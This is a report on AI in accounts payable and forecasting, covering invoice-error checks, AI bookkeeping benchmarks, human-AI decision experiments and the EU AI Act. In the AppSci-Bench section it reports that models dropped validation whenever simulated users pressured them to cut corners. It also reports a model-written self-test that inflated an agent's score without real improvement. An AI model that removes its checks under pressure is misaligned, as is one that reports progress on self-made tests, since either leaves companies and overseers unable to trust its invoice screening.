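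Experience does not entirely remove the problem. MIT Sloan reports that accountants in general still tended to follow the AI when it suggested diverging categories for uncertain transactions. General wariness does not seem to prevent this, since 62% of those surveyed said they worried about errors in AI output.

These findings are also correlations. Firms may give senior accountants different clients, for whom a low confidence score means something else. Accountants who intervene may also replace correct codes with wrong ones. If the software assigns 100 account codes with a calibrated confidence of 60% each, about 60 are right, so an accountant who replaces all 100 has to get more than that right to improve the books. Still, if a firm's own checks confirm that its senior accountants do better on low-confidence transactions, it could send them all such transactions directly. This appears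 to be more reliable than showing a warning to whoever handles the client.

### Errors a reviewer has to catch

A three-way match can find only errors that make the invoice, the order and the record of goods received disagree. The table applies this to the earlier order for 50 chairs at $100 each.

| Error | Example | Does a three-way match detect it? | Other check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread field | The software reads a price of $103 as $108 | Only if the order or receipt contains the field and the difference exceeds the tolerance | Arithmetic, then the original document |
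| Duplicate | The supplier sends the same bill twice | Only if the system subtracts what it has already matched | Search for the same supplier, amount and date |
| Wrong quantity | Bill for 50 chairs, 48 delivered | Yes, if the warehouse counted correctly | Recount |
| Wrong price | $103 instead of $100 | Only above the tolerance | Contract or price list |
| Wrong account code | Chairs booked as stationery | No | A second accountant, or earlier invoices |
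| Changed bank details | Correct bill with a fraudster's account number | No | Call to the supplier on a known number |

Software can find many misread fields without a purchase order. Gosmar and Zenezini's system checks that the line quantities add up to the total, that the VAT rate is legal and that the currency code exists. It can also have several models read the same document and flag any field on which they disagree. But an invoice number or a bank account number isn't part of any sum. If all the models misread an invoice number in the same way, nothing looks wrong, and a second copy of the bill may later get through because its number seems new.

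A three-way match catches a duplicate bill if the company has set it up to subtract each billed quantity from the quantity ordered and received, which leaves nothing for the second bill to match. If the system compares each bill with the full order, both pass. Bills without a purchase order, such as those for rent or legal fees, don't go through a three-way match, so the company needs a separate search for duplicates.

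The receipt is also only as accurate as the count behind it. If a warehouse worker signs for 50 chairs without opening the boxes, the order, receipt and invoice will match even if the boxes hold a different number. A reviewer who compares the three documents again won't find the error unless someone also counts the chairs.

Fraudulent bank details are the hardest case, because everything else on the invoice can be genuine. A criminal who has got into a supplier's email knows the order number, quantity and price, and changes only the bank account. None of the matched documents shows who owns that account. Software can stop the payment if the account differs from the one in the supplier file, but suppliers sometimes change banks, and a legitimate change looks the same on the invoice as a fraudulent one.

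The reviewer therefore has to call the supplier to confirm the new account, using a phone number that the company had before the change, because the number on the invoice may belong to the criminal. The reviewer should call when someone asks to change the supplier file, because once the new account is in the file, every later invoice will match it. Under segregation of duties, the person who makes the call and updates the file should not also release the payment.

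### How many errors reviewers catch

We found no independent measurements of how many errors accounts payable reviewers catch. The only figures we found are a vendor's own, for Gosmar and Zenezini's system. They tested it on 100 documents, five from each of 20 combinations of supplier and document type, and counted a document as correct only if every required field was right.

A language model that read the files directly got 60% of the documents right. Converting the layout into structured text and adding the other automatic steps raised this to 92.5%, and human review raised it to 98.5%. Review thus cut errors by 80%, from 7.5 to 1.5 per 100 documents. The earlier example of when an invoice is worth reviewing happens to assume the same catch rate.

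Using 80% as a general catch rate would be risky, because with so few errors a single document changes the result noticeably. The system also applied people's corrections to similar documents, so reviewers may not have found every error themselves. The test covered only errors in reading. It did not measure whether the same reviewers would notice an inflated price, a wrong account code or a new bank account, or how they would do at the end of a long day.

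A company can measure its own catch rate by adding invoices with known errors to the normal queue. If 100 of them contain a wrong bank account and reviewers stop 70, the catch rate for that error is about 70%. The company has to block the test invoices from payment, and it should test each kind of error separately.

### Agents that screen invoices

AI agents can also do part of the screening. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can build such an agent. The model interviews a simulated business user, looks through the company's data, and then programs the agent. The agent has to compare 60 new supplier invoices with contracts and company policy and flag those that a person should stop and review.

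The model does not get the rule for deciding which invoices to flag, and the data it can see while building contain no examples of several kinds of fault. It has to ask the user about them, much as a new employee would. The score for the invoice task has four parts:

- whether the agent was right to flag or not flag each invoice (30%)
- the share of faulty invoices it flagged (30%)
- whether it named the right kind of fault (20%)
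- whether the reason it gave was specific enough for an accounts payable reviewer to act on, as judged by a language model (20%)

The main results combine these into one number, which the table shows for the invoice task. Each model built three agents separately, and only the lowest of their three scores counts for each invoice. "Self-testing" means the researchers also told the model to write its own test and use it to improve the agent.

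| Model and programming framework | Without self-testing | With self-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, AppSci-Agent | 97.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 55.2% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, AppSci-Agent | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 13.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.5, AppSci-Agent | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 81.4% | 16.3% |
| Kimi K3, AppSci-Agent | 19.0% | 15.0% |

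Claude Opus 5's 97% is not enough to show that it is almost ready for use, because the same model scored 26% in the same framework when told to test its own work. Self-testing probably did not cause the drop, since its effect across all seven of the benchmark's tasks was no larger than the variation between builds. Much of the difference seems to be luck. If one of the three agents does not work at all, every invoice scores zero, so a low score can result from a broken program as well as from poor judgment. A company that commissions a single agent could get a very good or a very bad one.

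A model's own test may not show whether an agent has improved at checking invoices. In one case, the agent's score rose by 55 points on a test that Claude Opus 4.8 had written but did not change on a set of 60 invoices. A company should therefore test the agent on invoices the model has not seen and score it against answers from the company's own accountants.

Two people also built invoice screeners with Claude Opus 4.8 as an assistant, and both screeners scored 99%. Three agents that the model built alone averaged 72% and varied widely. The questions people asked may explain part of the difference, since across all tasks people obtained 83% of the requirements from the simulated user, while the best model obtained 65%. Two people are a very small sample, and they rated this task the easiest of the seven, but the result suggests that a person can contribute more by explaining the company's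 rules before the agent starts than by checking its output later.

The simulated users also pressured the models, for example by asking them to cut corners. Across the benchmark, the models mostly did not yield when users openly disagreed with them, but they dropped validation in every measured attempt to get them to do so, so a manager in a hurry could have the checks removed from an invoice agent just by asking.

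### Tests of bookkeeping

Screening covers one decision, whereas a bookkeeper has to find the documents, work out what happened and record it. The best recent test of that work is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026), which contains 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, each at the end of a month. The AI data company Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, which has an AI accounting product. The tasks include posting supplier bills, reconciling two sets of records and calculating accruals. For each task, the model has to find and read an average of 7.5 files, and the experts who wrote the tasks planted contradictions in the files.

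The experts also broke each correct answer down into criteria, about 14 per task. Claude Fable 5 met the most, 56.4%, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5%. On data entry, which includes posting bills and invoices, Claude Fable 5 met 58.6%.

The results are much lower when the whole answer has to be right. Each model tried every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once, the highest share of any model. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks, or about four of the 160, completely right all eight times.

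The 2.6% probably understates how consistent the models are. An AI judge marked the answers, and when the researchers compared it with experts, it wrongly rejected about 2.6% of the criteria that an answer had met. The median task has ten criteria. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a perfect answer to such a task would get full marks about 77% of the time, and eight perfect answers in a row would all get full marks only about 13% of the time. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. The average share of criteria met is less sensitive to these mistakes, because one wrong mark does not fail the whole task.

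Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that most failures were in reasoning: 79.2% for Claude Fable 5, 75.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.1% for Muse Spark 1.1. For example, a model might notice a discrepancy and then leave it out of the final journal entry. A reviewer who sees only the entry would not know that the software had found the problem, so it helps if the software lists the discrepancies it found next to its proposed entry. Running the models in a system designed for accounting work raised their scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

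*Crypto Accounting Bench* (September 2026) tests whether models can write complete journal entries for transactions in crypto-assets. Counting the best of three attempts, 97.8% of the amounts were correct, but the best model got only 56.78% of the tasks fully right in at least one of three attempts. The models mostly failed at choosing the right account and including every line the entry needed. Reviewers should therefore check the accounts and look for missing lines, because checking only that the amounts agree and the entry balances would miss these errors, as would a three-way match.

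A bookkeeping entry can be correct but cite the wrong supporting documents. In one part of *FinBalance* (2026), a test of reconciling several documents, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions to cite the right ones barely helped. A reviewer who opens the cited invoice may reject a correct entry or spend several minutes looking for the right document.

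Older models could already do simpler invoice tasks almost perfectly. In *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026), agents read synthetic invoices and looked up and updated records in a database. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 1,980 cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 99.3%. The test mainly measured whether the agents used their tools correctly. The researchers inspected 200 failures by smaller models and found that in about two thirds, the model had written an answer instead of using the tool. A reviewer could therefore read a plausible sentence about an invoice the agent had never looked up, so checking the database record is safer than relying on the agent's answer.

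### Why an average does not show which invoices to release

Suppose software processes 10,000 invoices and gets 97% right. The company knows that about 300 are wrong but not which ones. It could release all 10,000 and accept the errors, or review them all and save no labour. To release some and review the rest, it needs a score or rule that separates riskier invoices from safer ones. A system with a reliable confidence score can therefore be more useful than a more accurate system without one.

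Partial credit makes the average even less informative. If the software gets the supplier, the date and the amount right but the bank account wrong, it scores 75% on those four criteria, but the company loses the whole payment. The invoice task of *AppSci-Bench* includes missed faults as one part of the score, but an agent can still miss faults and get a high combined score. If 10 of 60 invoices were faulty, an agent that flagged none would classify 50 correctly, or about 83%.

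The share of faulty invoices also affects what a test result means. Suppose an agent catches 90% of faulty invoices and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. In a test where 300 of 1,000 invoices are faulty, about 4.3% of the invoices it releases are faulty. In a company where only 10 in 1,000 are faulty, that falls to about 0.1%, but more than five in six of its flags are false alarms. A company therefore has to repeat the calculation with its own share of faulty invoices.

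Benchek and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, models scored lower on tasks where they processed more text, probably because those tasks were harder. Long processing may therefore be a warning sign. A company could try having a person review invoices that take the software unusually long, but it would first have to check on its own invoices that these contain more errors.

### Automation without a human step

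All of this assumes that someone looks at the output before it has consequences. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined how often people build that step into their automations. They analysed 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform on which users connect AI models to email, databases and other services with little programming. For each, they traced whether the AI's output could reach an outside action, such as sending a message or changing a record, and what came in between.

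| What lies between the AI and the action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rules or checks | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A person | 167 | 2.78% |
| No route from the AI to an action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| The researchers could not trace the AI step | 372 | 6.20% |

Of the 4,268 workflows with a route to an action, only 3.9% included a person. The researchers looked for clear signs of approval, such as a special approval step or the words "wait for approval", so they may have missed some human checks. They also counted any step that might affect another service as an action, which could include saving an email draft for someone to send later. But they counted a workflow with several routes as human-controlled if just one of them passed through a person.

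The workflows are public templates, many of them examples or demonstrations, and they cover far more than accounting. The figures describe how people design such templates, so they do not show that companies pay 97% of their invoices without review. A company that copies a template for its accounts department should still check whether the template has an approval step, because most do not.

One of the templates processes invoices. A user uploads an invoice to the messaging service Slack, software converts the image into text, and a Claude model extracts fields such as the supplier and the amount due. The workflow then repairs the output's format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with database records. In clear cases, it updates the database or archives the invoice by itself. In ambiguous cases, it sends a Slack message and waits for a person to approve the invoice as paid, approve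 it as unpaid or archive it.

Tang and colleagues point out that these checks do not fully compare the extracted data with the original invoice. If the model reads $5,150 as $5,510, the amount is in the right format and the invoice is not a duplicate, so the workflow may classify it as a clear case. The person sees only the cases classified as ambiguous. Nothing in the template compares the bill with an order or a delivery. The template tracks payments, which is less risky than making them. A company that extended it to release money would have to add those comparisons, a check of the supplier's bank account, and a rule that a payment stays blocked if nobody answers the Slack message.

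## Laboratory experiments on how people use automated advice

Human review of automated decisions helps only if reviewers accept the right proposals and reject the wrong ones. Company records seldom show whether they do, because nobody re-examines most accepted invoices. Laboratory experiments can measure this because researchers know the correct answer to every case and control who sees which advice.

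The basic design compares people working alone, the system working alone, and people deciding with the system's advice. Suppose people alone code 80 of 100 invoices correctly, the software alone codes 90, and people with the software code 87. The software helped the people, but the company would have had fewer mistakes if the software had decided alone. An experiment that didn't test the software alone would show only the gain of seven.

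Reliance needs its own measurement. For forecasts, researchers can ask for the participant's own estimate, show the system's, and then ask for a final figure. The weight on the advice is

(final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

A participant who first estimates 140, sees advice of 100 and settles on 120 gives the advice a weight of one half. Whether that is too much depends on which estimate was closer to the truth. Acceptance rates also don't show whether people relied on the advice correctly. If 10 of 100 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 10 accepts 90% and makes no mistakes. A reviewer who rejects 10 correct proposals instead also accepts 90% but makes 20 mistakes, because the 10 wrong ones are accepted too.

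### Rejecting a model after seeing its errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on the subject, five studies with almost 2,400 participants in total. In the first, 361 people used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well business students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, some saw the model's forecasts and the results, some did both, and a control group did neither. All participants then chose whether to be paid according to their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

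In the paid round, the model was off by an average of 22 percentiles and the participants by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. In another task, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing its results still made them less likely to bet on it.

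Participants judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. The effect also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride does not fully explain it.

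When Dietvorst and colleagues made the target easier by paying participants for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5, participants became more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and fewer chose the model. The convenience store managers who followed their ordering software least when it was most precise may have made the same mistake of gaining confidence in their own judgment but not in the software.

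Most participants who had seen no results chose the model, so these findings don't mean that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They complain that others have cited research on how people react to seeing algorithms err as if it measured how often people use algorithms at all.

Participants in the experiment had to choose one forecaster for all ten cases, whereas a planner can accept one forecast and change the next. They also saw no information that the model didn't use. A planner who rejects a forecast after last month's error may be overreacting, but may also know that a customer is about to leave.

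### Letting people change the model's forecasts

People who reject a model because they cannot correct its errors might accept it if they could. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with 288 people who predicted school students' percentiles in a maths test. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

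People were about as likely to choose a model they could adjust slightly as one they could adjust more. In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose a model they could not change, compared with 71% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5 and 68% by up to 2. Those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average. In both studies, the groups that could make changes also had smaller errors and earned more.

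In a third study, people worked with the model, learned how they had done and then chose a method for another round. Those who had been able to change the forecasts were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the model and were more willing to use an algorithm again. Limiting the size of their changes led to better forecasts in the second round.

Greater acceptance improved accuracy here because the model forecast better than the participants did. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the gain to people using the model more often, not to any improvement in their own forecasting. If the model had been worse than the participants, the same offer would have persuaded them to give up better judgments. A company whose statistical package is barely more accurate than using last month's sales as the forecast should therefore improve the package before trying to persuade planners to use it.

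A tight limit can also prevent planners from making full use of information the software lacks, which is the reason for having a planner. Suppose the system forecasts 100 units, a promotion will raise demand to 140, and the planner can change the forecast by at most 10%. The planner may be happy to use the software, but the forecast will be at least 30 units too low. The experiment could not detect this problem because its participants had no such extra information. A company could keep the limit for routine changes and lift it when the planner names a specific event.

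### People with AI against the better of the two

Single experiments can favour either side, so *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

The researchers expressed every effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If people's scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the average score was 2.3 points worse.

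| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

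People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. About 85% of the effects came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, as they do when approving an invoice or picking an account code. Results looked more favourable for creation tasks, such as writing a text, but these accounted for only 34 effects and the gain could be due to chance.

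The effect of combining people with AI depended most on which performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision.

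In the hotel review experiment, accuracy fell from 73% for the AI alone to 69% with human review because participants rejected more correct answers than wrong ones. This is the only possible cause, since each review was either genuine or fake and rejecting a wrong answer always corrected it. A company in the same position would improve its results by removing the override, or by reserving it for cases in which the reviewer knows more than the AI.

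*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own view, although both presumably drew on much of the same evidence. This second error is the correlation neglect in Amin and colleagues' model.

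In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which is another reason not to rely on a displayed confidence score alone. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive, but the estimate was too uncertain to count as evidence of a gain.

The benchmark is also demanding. A company can match the better of the two only if it knows in advance which is better, and perhaps nobody knows this for a new product or supplier. Chance also inflates the benchmark a little, because researchers pick the higher of two measured averages. The experiments varied so much that their average result is a poor prediction for any one company.

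### Newer AI and a chance to learn

The 2024 result might have been due to old software. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect in either direction. The original researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) combined 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

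The second figure rests on only 171 effects, because most of the newer experiments did not measure the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this was an association, not a randomised comparison. AI agents searched for and selected the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage but describe these checks as too small to establish reliability. Still, there is no sign in the newer evidence that better models alone have solved the problem.

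In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and attributed it more to the design of the experiments than to the participants. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

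Only ten papers included conditions with feedback on the correct answers. With feedback, the combination had a g of +0.12 against the better of the two, compared with −0.17 without it, but the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger where the AI explained its answers, with a g of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. The +0.30 estimate comes from only 24 effects and is compatible with no gain. No study had randomly varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues treat the pattern as a reason for new experiments. The pattern does make sense, because an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the answer is right, and people need to see results to learn which explanations to trust.

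Feedback also led participants to abandon the better model in the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, but they saw only 10 or 15 noisy results before having to choose one forecaster permanently. Someone who can choose case by case may learn that the software forecasts ordinary weeks well but promotions poorly. A company could therefore show planners the average errors of the software and of their overrides for each type of case, instead of a list of last month's misses. Invoice reviewers would need the results of random checks.

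### Errors that reviewers miss

Automation bias matters only when the system is wrong, so an average over all cases can hide it. In the bird experiment, the AI was wrong in 27 of every 100 cases and people using it were wrong in 10, so they missed at most 10 of its 27 errors, or 37%. The same calculation gives no upper limit for the hotel task, because people with the AI made more errors than the AI itself.

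Neither result applies to an invoice system that is wrong once in a hundred cases. Reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct proposals may look less carefully than people who have just caught several mistakes, but short experiments are a poor way to test this. With 30 cases and an error rate of 1%, about three quarters of participants would finish without seeing an error. A meta-analysis of such studies cannot show whether people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

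A company could test this by planting the same kinds of faults, such as changed bank details, in two queues and assigning reviewers to them at random. In one queue, 1% of invoices would be faulty, and in the other, 10%. If 50 reviewers each checked 200 invoices in the first queue, they would see 100 faults in total. The company would then compare the share of faults caught in each queue.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure when errors are rare and expensive. Suppose 10 of 1,000 invoices are wrong. One reviewer approves everything and makes ten mistakes. Another catches five of the errors but spoils five correct invoices, which also makes ten. Both are right 99% of the time. If a missed error costs €1,200 and a spoiled invoice €50, as in the earlier example, the first reviewer's mistakes cost €12,000 and the second's €6,250. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include such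 costs, and note that people may be worth keeping where they prevent rare disasters, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

### An inventory game with a language model

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played up to three rounds of a game, each with one fashion product from the retailer H&M's sales data. In every period, they saw the product description, their stock, past demand and the costs, and decided how much to order. Deliveries could arrive late or not at all.

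A conventional inventory rule estimated demand from past sales, set a target stock and subtracted what was already on order. A language model could then revise the rule's proposal and give reasons. The paper's main results from tests without people are for Gemini 3 Flash. Each participant played under three arrangements, which the researchers randomly assigned to the products.

The score is profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock.

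| Who decided the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Inventory rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the rule's proposal | 0.466 |
| Language model, after seeing the rule's proposal | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing both proposals and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People who saw both proposals earned about 10% more than the best arrangement without human–AI collaboration. They outperformed the language model alone by far more than chance would explain. They also did better than people who could only give the model general guidance, and that guidance did not raise the model's score. This result suggests that people contribute more by deciding single orders than by the strategic steering that Zalando's staff do. But each player managed one product at a time, and nobody can give hundreds of thousands of prices that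 much attention.

The players had little information that the model lacked, but they added value by noticing things it missed. When a delivery got lost, the rule kept counting it as stock on its way and so ordered too little. The language model did not always detect this, and the players raised its orders. They also reacted to jumps in demand and to the seasons. Two decision-makers with the same information can therefore complement each other if they miss different things.

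The 10% gain comes from comparing averages, and an average can rise even if no player beats both their own solo score and the model's. Suppose one player would score 0.4 alone, another would score 0.6, and the model scores 0.5. If the weaker player copies the model and the stronger one ignores it, the weaker player scores 0.5, the same as the model, and the stronger one still scores 0.6. Their average is 0.55, which is higher than both the model's score and the players' solo average of 0.5.

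Baek and colleagues therefore also compared the results of people who used the language model with the better of two results, each player's own solo result and the model's. The average gain over this benchmark was 0.048 for the first product, −0.012 for the second and 0.022 for the third, and only the first was clearly different from zero. The gains average about 0.02 across the three products, less than half the headline gain of 0.05.

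No player played the same product both with and without the language model, so the researchers calculated the smallest share of players who must have gained. For any score t,

share who gained ≥ share at or below t without collaboration − share at or below t with it

where "without collaboration" means the better of the player's own result and the model's. If 80% would score 0.5 or less without collaboration and only 40% do with it, at least 40% must have gained. Choosing the t with the largest gap gave minimum shares of 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9% for the three products. With only about 20 players in each group, though, chance alone could produce a gap of more than ten points, so these estimates are probably too high.

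The experiment has other limits. Its "human alone" group still saw the inventory rule's proposal. The players volunteered, and their results did not affect their grades. When a product was out of stock, the game still revealed true demand, which a shop could not observe. A stronger model might notice lost deliveries by itself. Baek and colleagues say better models or ways of giving guidance could reverse the advantage of deciding each order.

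### Correcting the input or the order

The car parts experiments did not settle whether a person should correct the forecast a rule uses or the decision the rule produces. Baek and colleagues made a similar comparison on 1,320 simulated inventory problems, with a language model in place of the person. In one arrangement, the model estimated demand and delivery times and the rule calculated the order. In the other, the rule proposed an order and the model could change it.

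When delivery times were fixed, correcting the inputs worked slightly better than correcting the order, scoring 0.537 against 0.525 on the problems based on real sales. When deliveries were unreliable and some never arrived, correcting the order worked far better, scoring 0.385 against 0.218. The rule had no way to write off a lost delivery, so even a good demand estimate led to a bad order. A planner should probably correct the forecast when the rule's assumptions hold and the order when they fail.

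Working alone, the language model adjusted too little to the cost of holding stock. It ended about 74% of periods with stock left over when holding stock was expensive and 76% when it was cheap. With the inventory rule, the share rose from 47% to 60%. A reviewer of a language model's orders should therefore check whether they reflect the cost of excess stock, even if the model's explanation of demand is convincing.

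### Better ways to ask for human judgment

In Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's method, described earlier, people provide an adjustment instead of a full forecast. For a promotion, a planner would estimate the extra units it will sell, not total sales. A company could test the method by randomly assigning planners to provide either an adjustment or a full forecast, then comparing the errors in the resulting forecasts separately for products with and without a known event.

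Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong address the habit of always averaging one's own forecast with the system's. A planner with this habit puts the same weight on advice even for promotions that only the planner knows about. Baek and colleagues list this work among attempts to improve joint decisions by making the algorithm more transparent. For example, a screen could list the events already in the forecast so that the planner can see whether a promotion is missing.

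A good forecast of a promotion's effect can help planners more than extra information. Fahimnia and colleagues cite an experiment by De Baets and Harvey in which forecasters received statistical forecasts that fully included the effect of promotions. This almost eliminated their bias and cut their random error by 20%. Fahimnia and colleagues also cite studies in which forecasters misread the output of promotion models and adjusted too much, and in which promotional information of unclear value made forecasts worse. The results may differ because forecasters don't always understand what a forecast already includes.

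Fahimnia and colleagues tested how forecasts are affected by a number that forecasters ought to ignore, the company's target for avoiding stockouts. Their 313 participants in Australia and the Netherlands were mostly experienced forecasters, and the products resembled those of two large consumer goods companies. Some products had a target of avoiding stockouts 85% of the time and others 98.5%. If demand is normally distributed with an expected value of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, the best forecast is 100 under either target, even though the company needs about 121 units to meet the first and 143 to meet the second.

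Participants were more inclined to forecast too high when the target was high and the product was on promotion. Whether the product was perishable made no clear difference, although excess stock of perishable goods soon becomes waste. A company could remove the target from the forecaster's screen and show it only to whoever sets the safety stock.

Asking for a forecast in parts can also improve it. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a manufacturing study, conducted outside the laboratory, in which forecasters had to break down expected sales by source of demand. Forecasts became more accurate and less optimistic, especially for products that had been hard to predict, and the company could manage its stock more efficiently. The method did not improve forecasts for products whose output was limited by scarce resources. Staff had the strongest motive to exaggerate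 these forecasts, and someone who wants a larger share of limited production can inflate the parts of a forecast as easily as the total.

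## Which operational systems fall under the AI Act's oversight rules

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will require human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. For those systems, the requirement applies even if experiments show that human review isn't worthwhile. Software that forecasts product demand or checks supplier invoices normally isn't high-risk. It can become high-risk if a company also uses it to make decisions about individual people, such as who works on Saturday, or to keep people safe.

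Some of these answers follow from the wording of the Act, and others rest on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Where neither text settles the matter, the answers are inferences. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The Commission took comments until 23 July and still called the text a draft in early September 2026 on its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, says the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

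### What the provider intends the software to do

The Act covers only AI systems, meaning machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A language model that reads invoices meets it, but a three-way match with a fixed tolerance probably doesn't, because people wrote the rule and the software infers nothing. Older forecasting packages are harder to classify, but this rarely matters for product demand forecasts, which normally fall outside the high-risk category.

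Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. In the Commission's view, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. A general-purpose assistant may therefore be high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any task without consistently ruling out high-risk uses.

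The deployer, the company that uses the system, can also take on the provider's duties if it changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a retailer could take on these duties if it bought software to forecast stock and then configured it to choose staff for shifts.

### Products and safety components under Annex I

Annex I lists EU product safety laws, which cover toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

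A forecast of how many lifts customers will order is not part of a lift, so the wording of this test excludes it. But an AI system inside a lift that detects worn parts whose failure could injure someone performs a safety function, so it can be high-risk even if it also orders the replacements.

The European Commission gives billing controls as an example of a function unrelated to safety. It also does not count purely financial loss as a danger to health, safety or property. An overpaid invoice or an overstocked warehouse therefore does not make the software that caused it a safety component.

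In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a similar distinction to the Act. AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation or performance optimisation are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's draft gives the example of household gas appliances, where an AI system that optimises combustion to save energy is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating is not, because a fault would just leave people cold or raise their bills.

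The same regulation moved machinery, which would include many warehouse robots, to a part of Annex I where the Act's human oversight article does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The uses listed in Annex III

A system can also be high-risk because of its intended use. The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Unless the Commission adds it later, a use that is not on the list is not high-risk under this annex, even if a lot of money depends on it.

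The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include forecasting how many chairs customers will buy, ordering the chairs, discounting them, matching the supplier's bill with the order, or choosing the ledger account for the expense. Poor forecasts or unreviewed invoices would not change this, because the classification depends on what a system is used for.

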